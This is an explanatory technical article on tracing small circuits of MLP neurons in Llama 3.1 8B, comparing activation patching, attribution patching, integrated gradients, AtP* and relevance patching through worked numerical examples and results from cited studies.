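# Finding Small Circuits of MLP Neurons with Gradients, and Testing Them by Ablation and Steering

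## Neurons, circuits and the question attribution answers

Circuit tracing is a branch of interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. It starts from one behaviour of a language model, such as choosing "are" over "is" after a plural subject, and looks for the internal components that produce it. Those components can be as large as a whole layer. The smallest that the architecture itself supplies are the neurons in the model's multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, and for several years most researchers thought single neurons were too muddled to be worth tracing. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argued that the field had given up on them too early. They use gradients to score how much every neuron contributes to the output, keep the highest scorers, then overwrite or rescale those neurons' activations and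 see what the model does. It is harder to establish whether such a test shows that the chosen neurons carry the computation, and the answer depends partly on what exactly a neuron is.

### The residual stream and the gated MLP layer

Much of this work uses Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with about eight billion parameters. Like other transformers, it splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, here a list of 4,096 numbers. The vectors then pass through 32 layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information from earlier token positions to later ones, and an MLP, which works on each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back on:

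new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. It is just the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the residual stream into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's most probable next token.

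The MLP layers hold most of the parameters. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, the 8B model has 14,336 hidden units in each MLP layer, and each hidden unit is what "neuron" means here. Every neuron has three weight vectors of 4,096 numbers, which works out at about 5.6 billion parameters across the model. Write g for the neuron's gate vector, u for its up vector and d for its column of the down projection. If z is the residual stream as it enters the MLP (after a rescaling step), the neuron's activation is

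a = SiLU(g · z) × (u · z)

where the dots are dot products and SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e^(−x)), a smooth function that stays close to zero for very negative x and close to x for large positive x. The neuron then adds a × d to the residual stream. The MLP output is the sum of these 14,336 contributions.

Suppose g · z is 2 and u · z is −3. SiLU(2) is about 1.76, so the activation is about −5.3, and the neuron adds −5.3 times d. At another token the activation might be 0.01, so the neuron would add almost nothing. Training fixed d, so the neuron's only direct effect is to add or subtract some multiple of it. Any more complicated effect comes from what later layers compute from the sum.

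Older transformers used a single input vector per neuron and a function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, so a neuron's activation was either zero or positive. Gated neurons can also have negative activations, and Gerstner and Schütze (2026) show in *GLUScope* how much that can matter. (They write "in" and "out" where others write "up" and "down".) One example is a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, a model from another family, whose output vector closely matches the unembedding direction for the word "again". On 67.7 per cent of the tokens they sampled, the gate product was positive and the up product negative, so the activation was negative and the neuron lowered the score for "again". On 17.34 per cent, both products were negative, which made the activation positive. The largest of these activations mostly occurred where "again" was a plausible next word, such as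 after "once". The examples where both products were positive showed no obvious pattern.

### Why the neuron axes are privileged

One could look for units inside an MLP layer either among the 14,336 activations before the down projection or among the 4,096 numbers of the MLP output after it. Each output number is a weighted sum over all 14,336 neurons, so the down projection has already mixed the neurons together.

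Mathematically, the activations differ in that they have what Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis, meaning that something in the architecture encourages features to line up with individual coordinates. The residual stream lacks this in principle. If one rotated it and adjusted every matrix that reads from or writes to it to compensate, the model would have different coordinates but exactly the same behaviour. Coordinate 7 of the residual stream therefore has no particular meaning. The same is true of coordinate 7 of an MLP output, because the layer adds its output directly to that stream.

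The same trick fails on the activations, because the nonlinearity acts on each number separately. For example, ReLU maps the vector (1, −1) to (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The results differ, so the choice of axes changes what the network computes. In a gated layer, the elementwise multiplication and the SiLU nonlinearity both have this effect.

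This argument shows that the neuron axes are special to the architecture, which is a reason to look there first, but it doesn't show that any neuron stands for something a person would recognise. The contrast with the residual stream is also less clear in trained models than in theory. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) examined the finding that residual stream coordinates have some special significance in practice, and tentatively attributed it to Adam, the optimiser that trains most of these models, because Adam normalises each dimension separately. Still, Arora and colleagues think the privileged basis is probably why their circuits were far smaller when they used activations as units than when they used MLP outputs.

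### Naming a neuron, and counting it

Papers on Llama refer to neurons by labels such as L23/N8079-. The first part is the layer and the second is the neuron's index within that layer. Both are counted from zero, so the layers run from L0 to L31 and the last neuron in each is N14335. The minus sign at the end means the neuron's activation is negative on the inputs being studied.

The sign belongs in the label because a neuron's positive and negative activations often occur on different kinds of text. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gave every MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the chat-tuned version, two automatic descriptions, one for its most positive activations and one for its most negative. One neuron's most negative activations came on passages about Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest, while its most positive came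 on phrases like "the east coast" and "eastern Sierra". The two kinds of text are less closely related for L19/N12056, a neuron in one of the circuits for subject-verb agreement. Arora and colleagues found that it goes negative on plural subjects in English and positive, less cleanly, on Spanish and Portuguese plural forms of "to be able to".

A neuron with a minus sign in its label can still support the answer. If its output vector points away from "Austin", a negative activation makes "Austin" more likely. The label also doesn't separate all the cases in Gerstner and Schütze's example, since a positive activation can come from two positive products or two negative ones.

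The weights of L19/N12056 are the same at every token position, but its activation differs between positions, and so does how later layers use it. Arora and colleagues therefore count the same neuron at two positions as two units, so a circuit with 200 units may contain fewer than 200 distinct neurons. For sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", where the verb has to agree with "secretaries", they gave L19/N12056 a score of 0.151 at the first noun, 0.037 at the preposition and 0.091 at the second noun, just before the verb. Averaging over positions would hide that the neuron matters most at the noun the verb has to agree with.

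### One pair of sentences

Given the prompt "The parents", a competent model should give "are" a higher logit than "is". Removing the "s" to get "The parent" should reverse that preference. The second prompt is a counterfactual input, a minimally changed version of the first with a different correct answer. Arora and colleagues build their agreement experiments from such pairs, which they take from an existing benchmark.

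The researchers measure the behaviour with a single number, the metric, which here is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" on the prompt "The parents". A lot of activity in the model raises both logits equally, such as activity representing that a verb is likely to come next, and the subtraction cancels it out. Some tasks, such as questions about state capitals, have no obvious rival answer to subtract, so there the researchers add up the five highest logits.

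An intervention overwrites an activation while the model runs and lets the rest of the computation continue. Suppose the metric on "The parents" is 4.0. We run the model on "The parent" and record a neuron's activation at the noun, then run "The parents" again with that one activation set to the recorded value. If the metric falls to 3.2, the neuron's effect is 0.8, which is how much of the preference for "are" depended on the neuron having its plural value rather than its singular one. This kind of replacement is called activation patching.

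An attribution score estimates a number like that 0.8, which is how much a neuron's activation at one position in one input contributes to a given metric, compared with some alternative activation value. Descriptions like those of Choi and colleagues instead identify which texts make the neuron fire. A neuron could fire on every plural noun in English and still have an effect of zero, because nothing downstream uses it to choose a verb.

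The measured effect also depends on the comparison value. If a neuron has the same activation on "The parents" and "The parent", the replacement changes nothing and the effect is zero, even though the model might be unable to produce any verb without that neuron. With this pair of prompts, the test finds neurons that carry grammatical number and leaves out those the model needs in the same way for both sentences.

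A circuit is a proposal about how the important units fit together. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on describing circuits automatically, defines it as a subgraph of the model's whole computation that leaves out whatever was irrelevant to the output. The nodes of its graphs are input tokens, MLP neurons at particular positions, and output logits. The edges are directed and weighted, and a large weight from one neuron to another means that the first contributed heavily to the second's activation. Attention heads still carry information about "parents" to later positions, but they are not nodes and appear only as part of the edges. A circuit of MLP neurons therefore describes only part of the mechanism, even if it passes every test.

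### Why many researchers left neurons for learned features

Early interpretability work, mostly on image models, found neurons that closely matched recognisable concepts. Researchers then found polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, give a mild example from a recent Qwen model, a neuron that responds mainly to Colorado and rarely to tornadoes. The problem looked severe in language models. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that they had made little progress with MLP layers because they had not found neurons they could interpret.

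The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis. An n-dimensional space has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but for many more that are nearly perpendicular. If a model needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons, and only a few concepts are present at a time, it can represent each concept as a direction spread over many neurons, with a little interference between concepts. Each neuron then helps represent many concepts, so looking at one neuron alone would be misleading.

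If that is right, it makes sense to look for the directions, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the most common tool for this. An SAE is a separate network trained on a model's activations. It turns each activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and then tries to reconstruct the original vector from that list. The entries of the list, called features, are often easier to interpret than neurons. However, researchers have to train a separate SAE for each place in the model, and the reconstruction is imperfect, so a circuit of SAE features includes an error term that nobody can interpret. Gerstner and Schütze also point to several recent studies in which SAEs failed to beat simpler baselines. Arora's and Tigges's groups both now argue for going back to neurons, at least as the first thing to try.

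### The cost of testing every neuron

Activation patching directly measures the effect of one neuron, but testing every neuron this way is slow because there are so many. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 × 14,336 = 458,752 of them at each token position. "The parents" takes up three positions, counting the marker that opens every input, which makes 1,376,256 possible nodes, each needing its own run of the model. At a hundred runs per second, a made-up but plausible speed, one prompt would take nearly four hours. Arora and colleagues used 300 training pairs for each type of sentence, which would take about seven weeks at the same speed, even if each sentence were only two words long. Testing every pair of neurons is infeasible, since there are about 105 billion pairs at a single position.

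Gradients can avoid this problem. The gradient of the metric with respect to an activation is how fast the metric changes as that activation changes slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes this rate for every neuron at every position in one backward pass, using compute of the same order as running the model once. Multiplying each rate by the difference between the neuron's activations on "The parents" and "The parent" gives an estimate of the effect of patching that neuron. The estimate can be inaccurate because the rate holds only for small changes, and swapping a plural activation for a singular one may not be a small change.

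## Scoring neurons with gradients

An attribution score estimates what activation patching would measure. It can mislead because the estimate is wrong or because patching itself misses something important. Both problems occur with MLP neurons, and each needs a different remedy.

### What the score has to estimate

Activation patching goes by several names. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list interchange intervention and causal tracing among them. Write a for a neuron's activation on the original prompt and a′ for its activation on the counterfactual prompt. Write m(a) for the metric on the original prompt, and m(a′) for the metric after patching in a′. Then

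effect = m(a) − m(a′)

For the neuron in the "parents" example, this was 4.0 − 3.2 = 0.8. A positive effect means the neuron's actual value supports the answer.

We could also patch in the other direction by running "The parent" and inserting the plural activation. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses logic gates to explain how the two directions can disagree completely. If either of two neurons is enough to produce the answer (A OR B), removing one from the original run changes nothing, but inserting one into the counterfactual run restores the answer. If the answer needs both neurons (A AND B), removing either one destroys the answer, but inserting only one has no effect. Removal therefore finds necessary neurons, and insertion finds sufficient ones. Arora and colleagues' scores estimate the effect of removal.

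### Replacing each patch with a slope

For small changes in activation, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

m(a′) ≈ m(a) + (a′ − a) × g

where g is the gradient ∂m/∂a at the original activation. Rearranging gives an estimate of the effect:

attribution score = (a − a′) × g

Suppose the neuron's activation is 2.0 on "The parents" and 0.5 on "The parent", and the gradient is 0.6. The score is 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a little above the measured effect of 0.8, because the metric doesn't change at a constant rate between the two activations.

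This is attribution patching, which Nanda developed while working at Anthropic. It takes one forward pass on each of the two prompts and one backward pass. Nanda counts a backward pass as about two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes. For "The parents" in Llama 3.1 8B, patching every neuron at every position would take over 300,000 times as much computation.

The metric affects how accurate the estimate is. A logit difference is linear in the final logits, while a log probability adds a nonlinear step, which the gradient may approximate badly. In *AtP*, a systematic test of attribution patching from Google DeepMind, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) still used log probability, partly because a task can have several plausible answers and no obvious alternative whose logit could be subtracted.

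To score a neuron on a whole task, researchers average its scores over many prompt pairs. Arora and colleagues average the signed scores, so a neuron that adds 0.5 on half the pairs and subtracts 0.5 on the rest scores zero. Kramár and colleagues average absolute values, which gives the same neuron 0.5 but doesn't show whether it helped or hurt. With either method, a neuron that matters a lot for only one name or word gets a low average.

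### Zero or a counterfactual value as the baseline

The comparison value a′ is called the baseline. It doesn't have to come from a counterfactual prompt. If it is zero, the score becomes a × g, or gradient times activation.

A neuron might have an activation of 3.0 on both "The parents" and "The parent", with a gradient of 0.5. It scores 0 against the counterfactual baseline because its activation is the same on both prompts. It scores 1.5 against a baseline of zero, and this score estimates how far the metric would fall if the neuron added nothing to the residual stream. The counterfactual baseline is therefore better for studying grammatical number, while the zero baseline is better for finding which neurons the model uses at all.

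The choice of baseline often depends on the available data. Counterfactual prompts have to line up with the originals token by token, which *Beyond Patching* (2026) lists as a requirement of the standard gradient methods for scoring connections. Most real text doesn't come in such pairs. Arora and colleagues therefore repeated their agreement experiments with a zero baseline, using only the original sentences to compute the scores.

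Setting an MLP neuron's activation to zero removes its contribution to the layer's output, but zero isn't necessarily a neutral value. If a neuron's activation is usually −0.4, setting it to zero shifts the residual stream away from what later layers normally receive. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) recommends a baseline that represents the absence of the cause and gives a near-zero prediction, such as a black image for an image classifier, but neurons have no equally obvious baseline.

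### Saturation, and averaging the gradient along a path

Suppose the metric is m = min(a, 1), where a is a neuron's activation, so the metric rises with the activation until a = 1 and then stays flat. The activation is 2 on the original prompt, and the baseline is 0. Patching in the baseline lowers the metric from 1 to 0, so the true effect is 1. But the gradient at a = 2 is 0, so the attribution score is 2 × 0 = 0. Taking the gradient at the baseline instead gives a score of 2 × 1 = 2, twice the true effect.

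Sundararajan and colleagues used this function, in a slightly different form, to argue for integrated gradients (IG). Instead of relying on the slope at one end, IG averages it over the whole path from the baseline to the actual value:

IG = (a − a′) × ∫₀¹ g(a′ + α(a − a′)) dα

Here g(·) is the gradient at the activation in brackets, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual value. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is therefore 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in activation, 2, gives the true effect of 1.

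A computer has to replace the integral with a sum over n points:

IG ≈ (a − a′) × (1/n) × Σ g(a′ + (i/n)(a − a′)), for i = 1 to n

With n = 1, the only point is the actual activation, and the formula reduces to attribution patching. With n = 10, the points are 0.2, 0.4, ..., 2.0. Four of them lie on the slope, five on the flat part and one exactly on the corner, where the gradient is undefined. The score is 0.8 if the software sets that gradient to 0 and 1.0 if it sets it to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues used between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations, whereas Arora and colleagues used 10.

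Sundararajan and colleagues designed IG for a network's inputs, such as the pixels of an image. All the inputs move together from the baseline to their actual values, and the scores add up to the total change in the output. This conservation property, which they call completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus.

By the same theorem, if one neuron moves while everything not downstream of it stays fixed, IG with enough steps exactly equals that neuron's patching effect. But one patched run measures this effect directly, without gradients. IG saves time only when many neurons move along a path together, and then it no longer estimates quite the same effect.

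### Three ways to use IG inside a network

Neurons are not inputs, so the integration path for integrated gradients (IG) can be chosen in more than one way. Researchers looking for "knowledge neurons", which supposedly store individual facts, applied IG to MLP neurons as early as 2021. Arora and colleagues compare the formulas of three versions, the oldest from 2018.

*How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) introduced conductance, which it describes as the flow of attribution through a hidden unit. To compute it, we move the input from its baseline to its actual value in small steps. At each step, we multiply the gradient of the metric with respect to the neuron by the change in the neuron's activation, and then we add up the products. The original formula required a lot of computation, but *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar,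 Su and Kundaje, 2018) showed that it is equivalent to path IG on the hidden layer, which standard gradient software can handle.

IG-inputs, from Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov's *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), also moves the input, by blending the token embeddings of the two prompts. But it averages the gradients first, then multiplies the average by the neuron's total change over the path. Arora and colleagues consider this a misspecified version of conductance, though a reasonable approximation when the neuron's activation changes at a roughly constant rate.

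IG-activations, which Arora and colleagues took from earlier work by Marks and colleagues, moves the activations in a straight line from a′ to a without changing the prompt.

A toy example shows how the three scores can differ. Let an input x go from 0 to 1, let the neuron's activation be y = 2x², and let m = min(y, 1). The activation ends at 2, and its true effect on m is 1. Conductance gives 1, because the gradient of m with respect to y is 1 while y rises from 0 to 1 and 0 afterwards. IG-activations also gives 1, as in the saturation example. For IG-inputs, y stays below 1 until x reaches about 0.71, so the average gradient is 0.71 and the score is 2 × 0.71 = 1.41. This score is too high because averaging the gradient first gives too much weight to the early steps, which make up 71% of the path but only half of the change in y.

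Blending the embeddings changes activations in every layer at once, and the mixtures of "parents" and "parent" correspond to no real text. With IG-activations, the researcher chooses which activations to change together. Arora and colleagues write the formula for one neuron, but ten backward passes can only cover hundreds of thousands of neurons if many of them change at the same time.

Conservation, meaning that the scores add up to the total change, holds only for a set of units that all the information has to pass through. The neurons in one MLP layer are not such a set, because the residual stream carries information around them.

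### Two neurons that can replace each other

Now suppose that two neurons affect the metric through

m = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

with a = b = 1 on the original prompt and baselines of 0. If either activation is 1, so is m. The gradient with respect to a is 1 − b, which is 0, and the gradient with respect to b is 0 for the same reason. Both neurons therefore get an attribution score of 0, yet removing both takes m from 1 to 0.

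This looks like saturation but has a different cause. The scores match the results of activation patching exactly, because removing either neuron alone changes nothing. A more careful estimate of the single-neuron effect would also be zero.

Moving both neurons together helps. Along the path a = b = t, with t going from 0 to 1, each gradient is 1 − t, which averages 0.5. IG therefore gives each neuron 0.5, and the two scores add up to the joint effect of 1. This works only if the neurons share a path. If they are in different layers and the researcher moves one layer at a time, the first neuron moves while the second stays at 1, and the scores go back to 0.

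The same 0.5 can also arise in the opposite case, where the output needs both neurons, as in m = a × b. The gradient with respect to a along the joint path is then t, which again averages 0.5.

| Relationship | Drop in m from removing one neuron | Rise in m from inserting one neuron | IG on the joint path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough: 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 each |
| Both are necessary: a × b | 1 | 0 | 0.5 each |

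So joint IG can detect that a redundant neuron matters, but the score doesn't measure the effect of removing it. We would have to patch the neurons separately and together to measure that.

The equal split is partly a convention too. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal credit to variables with identical roles and values. When the values differ, the split can look odd. For min(a, b), with a going from 0 to 1 and b from 0 to 3, IG gives all the credit to a, which is smaller throughout. An older method from economics, which averages over the orders in which a and b could change, gives each half. Sundararajan and colleagues say the preference between these answers is somewhat subjective.

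### Cancellation, and the repairs in AtP\*

A neuron can affect the output directly, by adding its output vector to the final residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers compute. The two effects can have opposite signs, in which case a modest error in estimating one can cause a large relative error in the total. For example, if the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10 per cent, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, which is ten times too small.

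Kramár and colleagues identified this as one of two common reasons why attribution patching overlooks important components. The other is saturation, mostly in attention. Each attention head turns its scores into weights with a softmax function, whose gradient is nearly zero when one weight is close to 1. Their improved method, AtP\*, includes a correction for each problem.

For attention, they recompute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after it. Doing this for all the heads takes less compute than two extra forward passes. The recomputation matters a lot for the query and key vectors that determine the attention weights, but it doesn't change the scores of MLP neurons.

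Their fix for cancellation, GradDrop, does apply to neurons. It repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through a different layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting scores. They divide by the number of layers minus one, because the pass that blocks the neuron's own layer gives 0. Suppose the model in the example has 32 layers and the whole indirect effect runs through one of them. Blocking that layer gives 1.00, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and the other 30 passes give 0.01 each. The new score is 1.30 / 31, or about 0.04. This is still too low, but it is about four times the old score, which may be enough for the neuron to be noticed.

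Kramár and colleagues tested this on the open model Pythia-12B, using a prompt that asks for Barcelona's country and a counterfactual prompt about Beijing and China. GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the most important neurons that plain attribution patching had overlooked. It helped less over a larger set of prompts, because cancellation tended to be specific to particular prompt pairs and averaging already reduced it. For neurons, they recommended AtP\* for single prompt pairs and plain attribution patching for larger sets.

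They also used the scores only to decide which neurons to patch first. They worked down the ranking and measured each neuron's effect by activation patching. Testing an unimportant neuron with a high score wastes one run, but an important neuron with a low score may never get tested. To look for neurons they had missed, they patched random groups from the rest of the list and calculated how large any remaining effect could plausibly be. They judged methods by how quickly they found the important neurons, so their results don't show how closely the scores match the measured effects.

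### Scores that need no gradient

The simplest alternative is to rank neurons by the size of their activations. This takes one run but doesn't account for whether anything downstream uses them. A better alternative is to rank them by their direct effect on the logits. Ignoring the final normalisation, this is the activation times the dot product of the neuron's output vector with the difference between the unembedding vectors for "are" and "is". It takes little compute, but it is always zero for neurons at earlier positions, because they can only reach the last position through attention. In "The secretaries near the cars", L19/N12056 had its highest attribution score at "secretaries", where its direct effect is zero.

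Kramár and colleagues also tried patching random groups of neurons. A neuron's score is the average effect of the groups that contain it minus the average effect of the groups that don't. This assumes that the neurons' effects add up. Where they don't, the score includes some of the interaction. If each group includes each neuron with probability 0.1, the redundant pair above would get 0.1 each instead of 0, because a tenth of the groups that contain one neuron also contain its partner. Another method is to patch fixed blocks of neurons and then search within the blocks that have large effects. Both methods were faster than testing every neuron, but attribution patching found the important components with much less compute than either.

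### How large the errors are in real models

Attribution patching works best when the patch changes little. In GPT-2 Small, Nanda found that it agreed well with activation patching for the outputs of single attention heads, but poorly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer. In deeper models, the results for whole MLP layers can be useless. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on 100 pairs of prompts in which the model has to work out who received an object, and found a correlation of 0.006 between their results for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large.

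*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that most of the error comes from the rest of the network rather than the component's own nonlinearity. The main error term is half the squared change in activation times the second derivative of the metric, which depends on everything downstream. That derivative was 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature of the component's own activation function, and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04).

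They correct the estimate by computing this second derivative. For MLP neurons measured before the nonlinearity, the correction reduced the error on the five most important components by 56 to 67 per cent. For neurons measured after the nonlinearity, as throughout the work on Llama circuits, it reduced the error by only 2 to 7 per cent. Zhang and Wang think this is because the metric is already close to linear in those activations. That is plausible, and Kramár and colleagues chose the same measuring point for the same reason, but the small reduction could also mean that the correction can't fix the kind of error that remains.

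In the redundant pair, for example, the second derivative with respect to either neuron alone is 0, so the corrected scores would still be 0. The correction also takes more compute than patching. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per component, whereas a single forward run with the patch in place would measure the effect exactly. Patching therefore seems simpler for a neuron with a doubtful score.

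The error varies a lot between tasks. On Llama 3.1 8B, Zhang and Wang measured the average error for the five most important attention heads, as a share of the range of true effects. It was about 20 per cent when the model had to identify the recipient of an object, and 53 per cent for factual recall. Splitting the correction into five steps reduced the error to 3.5 per cent for identifying the recipient, but only to 49 per cent for factual recall. On factual recall in the much smaller Pythia-410M, ten-step IG and the five-step correction both left an error of about 64 per cent, so using too few steps may not fully explain the error.

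It is also unclear how much IG improves the circuits built from the scores. Much of the evidence concerns edge attribution patching, which scores connections between components. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2024) showed that this method beat earlier automated methods even without IG. Hanna and colleagues then found that circuits from IG-inputs preserved more of the model's behaviour on many tasks, although circuits from activation patching sometimes did better still.

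Arora and colleagues report a less favourable comparison on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a shared set of circuit-finding tasks. The benchmark measures how far circuits of different sizes are from reproducing the full model's behaviour, so lower scores are better and 0 is ideal. Averaged over five tasks on Llama 3.1, plain attribution patching scored 0.08, IG-inputs 0.10 and IG-activations 0.16. The extra backward passes therefore don't guarantee a better circuit, although the ranking may not hold for neurons because these circuits consist of attention heads and whole MLP layers. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to noisy gradients in deep networks. Their alternative, relevance patching, keeps the single backward pass but sends it through a locally linearised version of the model.

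## Relevance patching: linearising the model before taking gradients

Relevance patching (RelP) adapts layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a 2015 method for explaining neural networks' predictions. LRP starts with the metric at the output and distributes it backwards through the network, one layer at a time. A unit's share of the total is its relevance, and LRP divides that share among the unit's inputs in proportion to what each contributed. Suppose a unit has inputs 3 and 4 with weights 2 and 1, so it computes 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. If its relevance is also 10, the first input gets 6 and the second gets 4.

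For a weighted sum like this, multiplying each input by its gradient gives the same answer, because the gradient is the weight. If a network consisted only of weighted sums, gradient times activation would conserve the total from one layer to the next. Nonlinear steps break this conservation, so LRP has a special rule for each kind.

RelP keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with ρ, the coefficient that these rules produce:

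RelP score = (a − a′) × ρ

The baseline a′ can again be zero or a counterfactual value, and relevance patching takes about as much compute as attribution patching. Arora and colleagues developed the method independently of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues and were the first to apply it to single MLP neurons. For subject-verb agreement, it found smaller circuits than ten-step IG did, with a tenth of the backward passes.

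### What the backward pass freezes

The forward pass runs as usual, so every activation and logit keeps its normal value. The backward pass treats some of the recorded values as constants and sends no gradient through them. This amounts to taking gradients in a simpler replacement model that agrees exactly with the real one on this input.

| Operation | Forward pass | Change to the backward pass |
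|---|---|---|
| Normalisation (RMSNorm) | xᵢ / √(ε + mean of x²) | Treat the denominator as a constant |
| SiLU | x × σ(x) | Treat σ(x) as a constant |
| Attention | Sum of attention weight × value vector | Treat the attention weights as constants |
| Product in a gated MLP | Gate term × up term | Halve the gradient |
| Linear layer | Weighted sum | None |

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and the value vectors hold the information that attention copies from earlier positions. Arora and colleagues apply all of these rules to Llama. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues describe the same rules but did not freeze the attention weights in their own experiments, which is an important difference.

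At x = 2, SiLU is 1.76. The curve's slope there is 1.09, and multiplying it by 2 gives 2.18, which is too high. The SiLU rule instead freezes σ(x) at 0.88, the slope of the straight line from the origin to that point, and 0.88 × 2 gives the correct 1.76. That slope is also the average gradient between 0 and 2, so for a single SiLU with a baseline of zero, RelP gives the same answer as IG with infinitely many steps.

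Normalisation causes the opposite problem. Doubling every number in the residual stream also doubles the denominator, so the normalised vector stays the same. For example, normalising (3, 4) turns the 3 into 0.85. For this output, input times gradient gives the 3 a score of 0.54 and the 4 a score of −0.54, which sum to zero. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues call this relevance collapse. Freezing the denominator changes the scores to 0.85 and 0, which sum to the output.

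### Why the gated product needs halving

A result called Euler's theorem covers both of these linearised operations and also explains the half rule. Suppose that multiplying all the inputs of a function f by c multiplies its output by c^k:

f(cx) = c^k × f(x)

Differentiating both sides with respect to c and then setting c = 1 gives

Σ xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ = k × f(x)

The left side is the sum of the input-times-gradient scores. It equals the output only if k = 1. Ordinary normalisation has k = 0 (ignoring ε), so its scores sum to zero. Freezing the denominator makes k = 1.

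A gated neuron still has k = 2 after the SiLU rule, because both the gate term and the up term grow with the input. Take a neuron with one input, x = 2, a gate weight of 1 and an up weight of 3. The gate product is 2, the up product is 6, and σ(2) is 0.881. The activation is

h = 0.881 × 2 × 6 = 10.57

With 0.881 frozen, h = 2.64 × x², so the gradient at x = 2 is 10.57. Multiplying it by x gives a score of 21.14, twice the activation. Halving the gradient makes the score equal to the activation, 10.57, with half passing through the gate and half through the up term.

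Without this rule, the attribution along a path would double at every gated MLP on the path. A path through ten of them would count 1,024 times as much as it should, so neurons in early layers would get enormous scores just because many layers follow them.

Arora and colleagues use this argument to prove that RelP conserves the total without the repeated gradient evaluations that IG needs. The proof is for a baseline of zero. Suppose instead that x is 1 on the counterfactual prompt, where the activation is 2.19. The true change is 8.38. RelP's coefficient is 10.57 / 2 = 5.28, and x changes by 1, so the score is 5.28. Attribution patching, which uses the ordinary gradient, gives 11.83, an error of about the same size in the other direction. Conservation alone therefore doesn't make RelP an accurate estimate of a counterfactual patch's effect.

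### Agreement with activation patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also tested RelP on the 100 prompt pairs for which attribution patching had failed in GPT-2 Large. The prompts came from templates such as "After John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a book to", and the second prompt in each pair swapped the two people. These are the correlations with activation patching for MLP outputs in eight models:

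| Model | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 |

RelP was also better than attribution patching for the residual stream in every model. For attention outputs, the gains were mostly small, and attribution patching was slightly better in GPT-2 Small (0.979 against 0.962).

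The improvement for MLP outputs is large, but it's less clear how much of it carries over to neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen2-7B, the model closest to Llama in size, had by far the lowest RelP correlation. The experiments also patched whole MLP outputs, which changes far more at once than patching a single neuron. Attribution patching is already more accurate for small changes, so RelP has less to correct in neurons. Correlation also ignores scale, so it would still be perfect if RelP made every score half as large as it should be. This wouldn't affect a ranking, but the scores would be wrong as estimates of effect size.

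### What a frozen factor hides

A neuron can affect the output by changing the attention weights of a later head. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.8 on "secretaries" and 0.2 on "cars", and that the value vectors from these two words would add 5 and 0 to the metric at a weight of 1. The head adds 4.0. If removing the neuron changes both weights to 0.5, the head adds only 2.5, so the neuron's effect through this head is 1.5. RelP freezes the attention weights, so it scores this effect as zero.

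RelP credits all 4.0 to whatever produced the value vectors, so the scores still add up to the right total, and checking conservation won't catch this kind of error. For an input like "The secretaries near the cars", a circuit built from these scores would tend to include neurons that represent the subject's number and leave out neurons that help the model find the subject.

Freezing σ has a similar effect on gates in later MLP layers. Suppose a later neuron's up product is 1, and an earlier neuron holds the later neuron's gate product at −4. Patching the earlier neuron would raise the gate product to 2 and the later neuron's activation from −0.07 to 1.76, so by the report's sign convention the effect on that activation is −1.83. Since σ(−4) is only 0.018, RelP's estimate is −6 × 0.018 / 2, or about −0.05. RelP therefore misses almost all of the earlier neuron's effect in keeping the gate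 shut. The ordinary gradient gives +0.32, which has the wrong sign.

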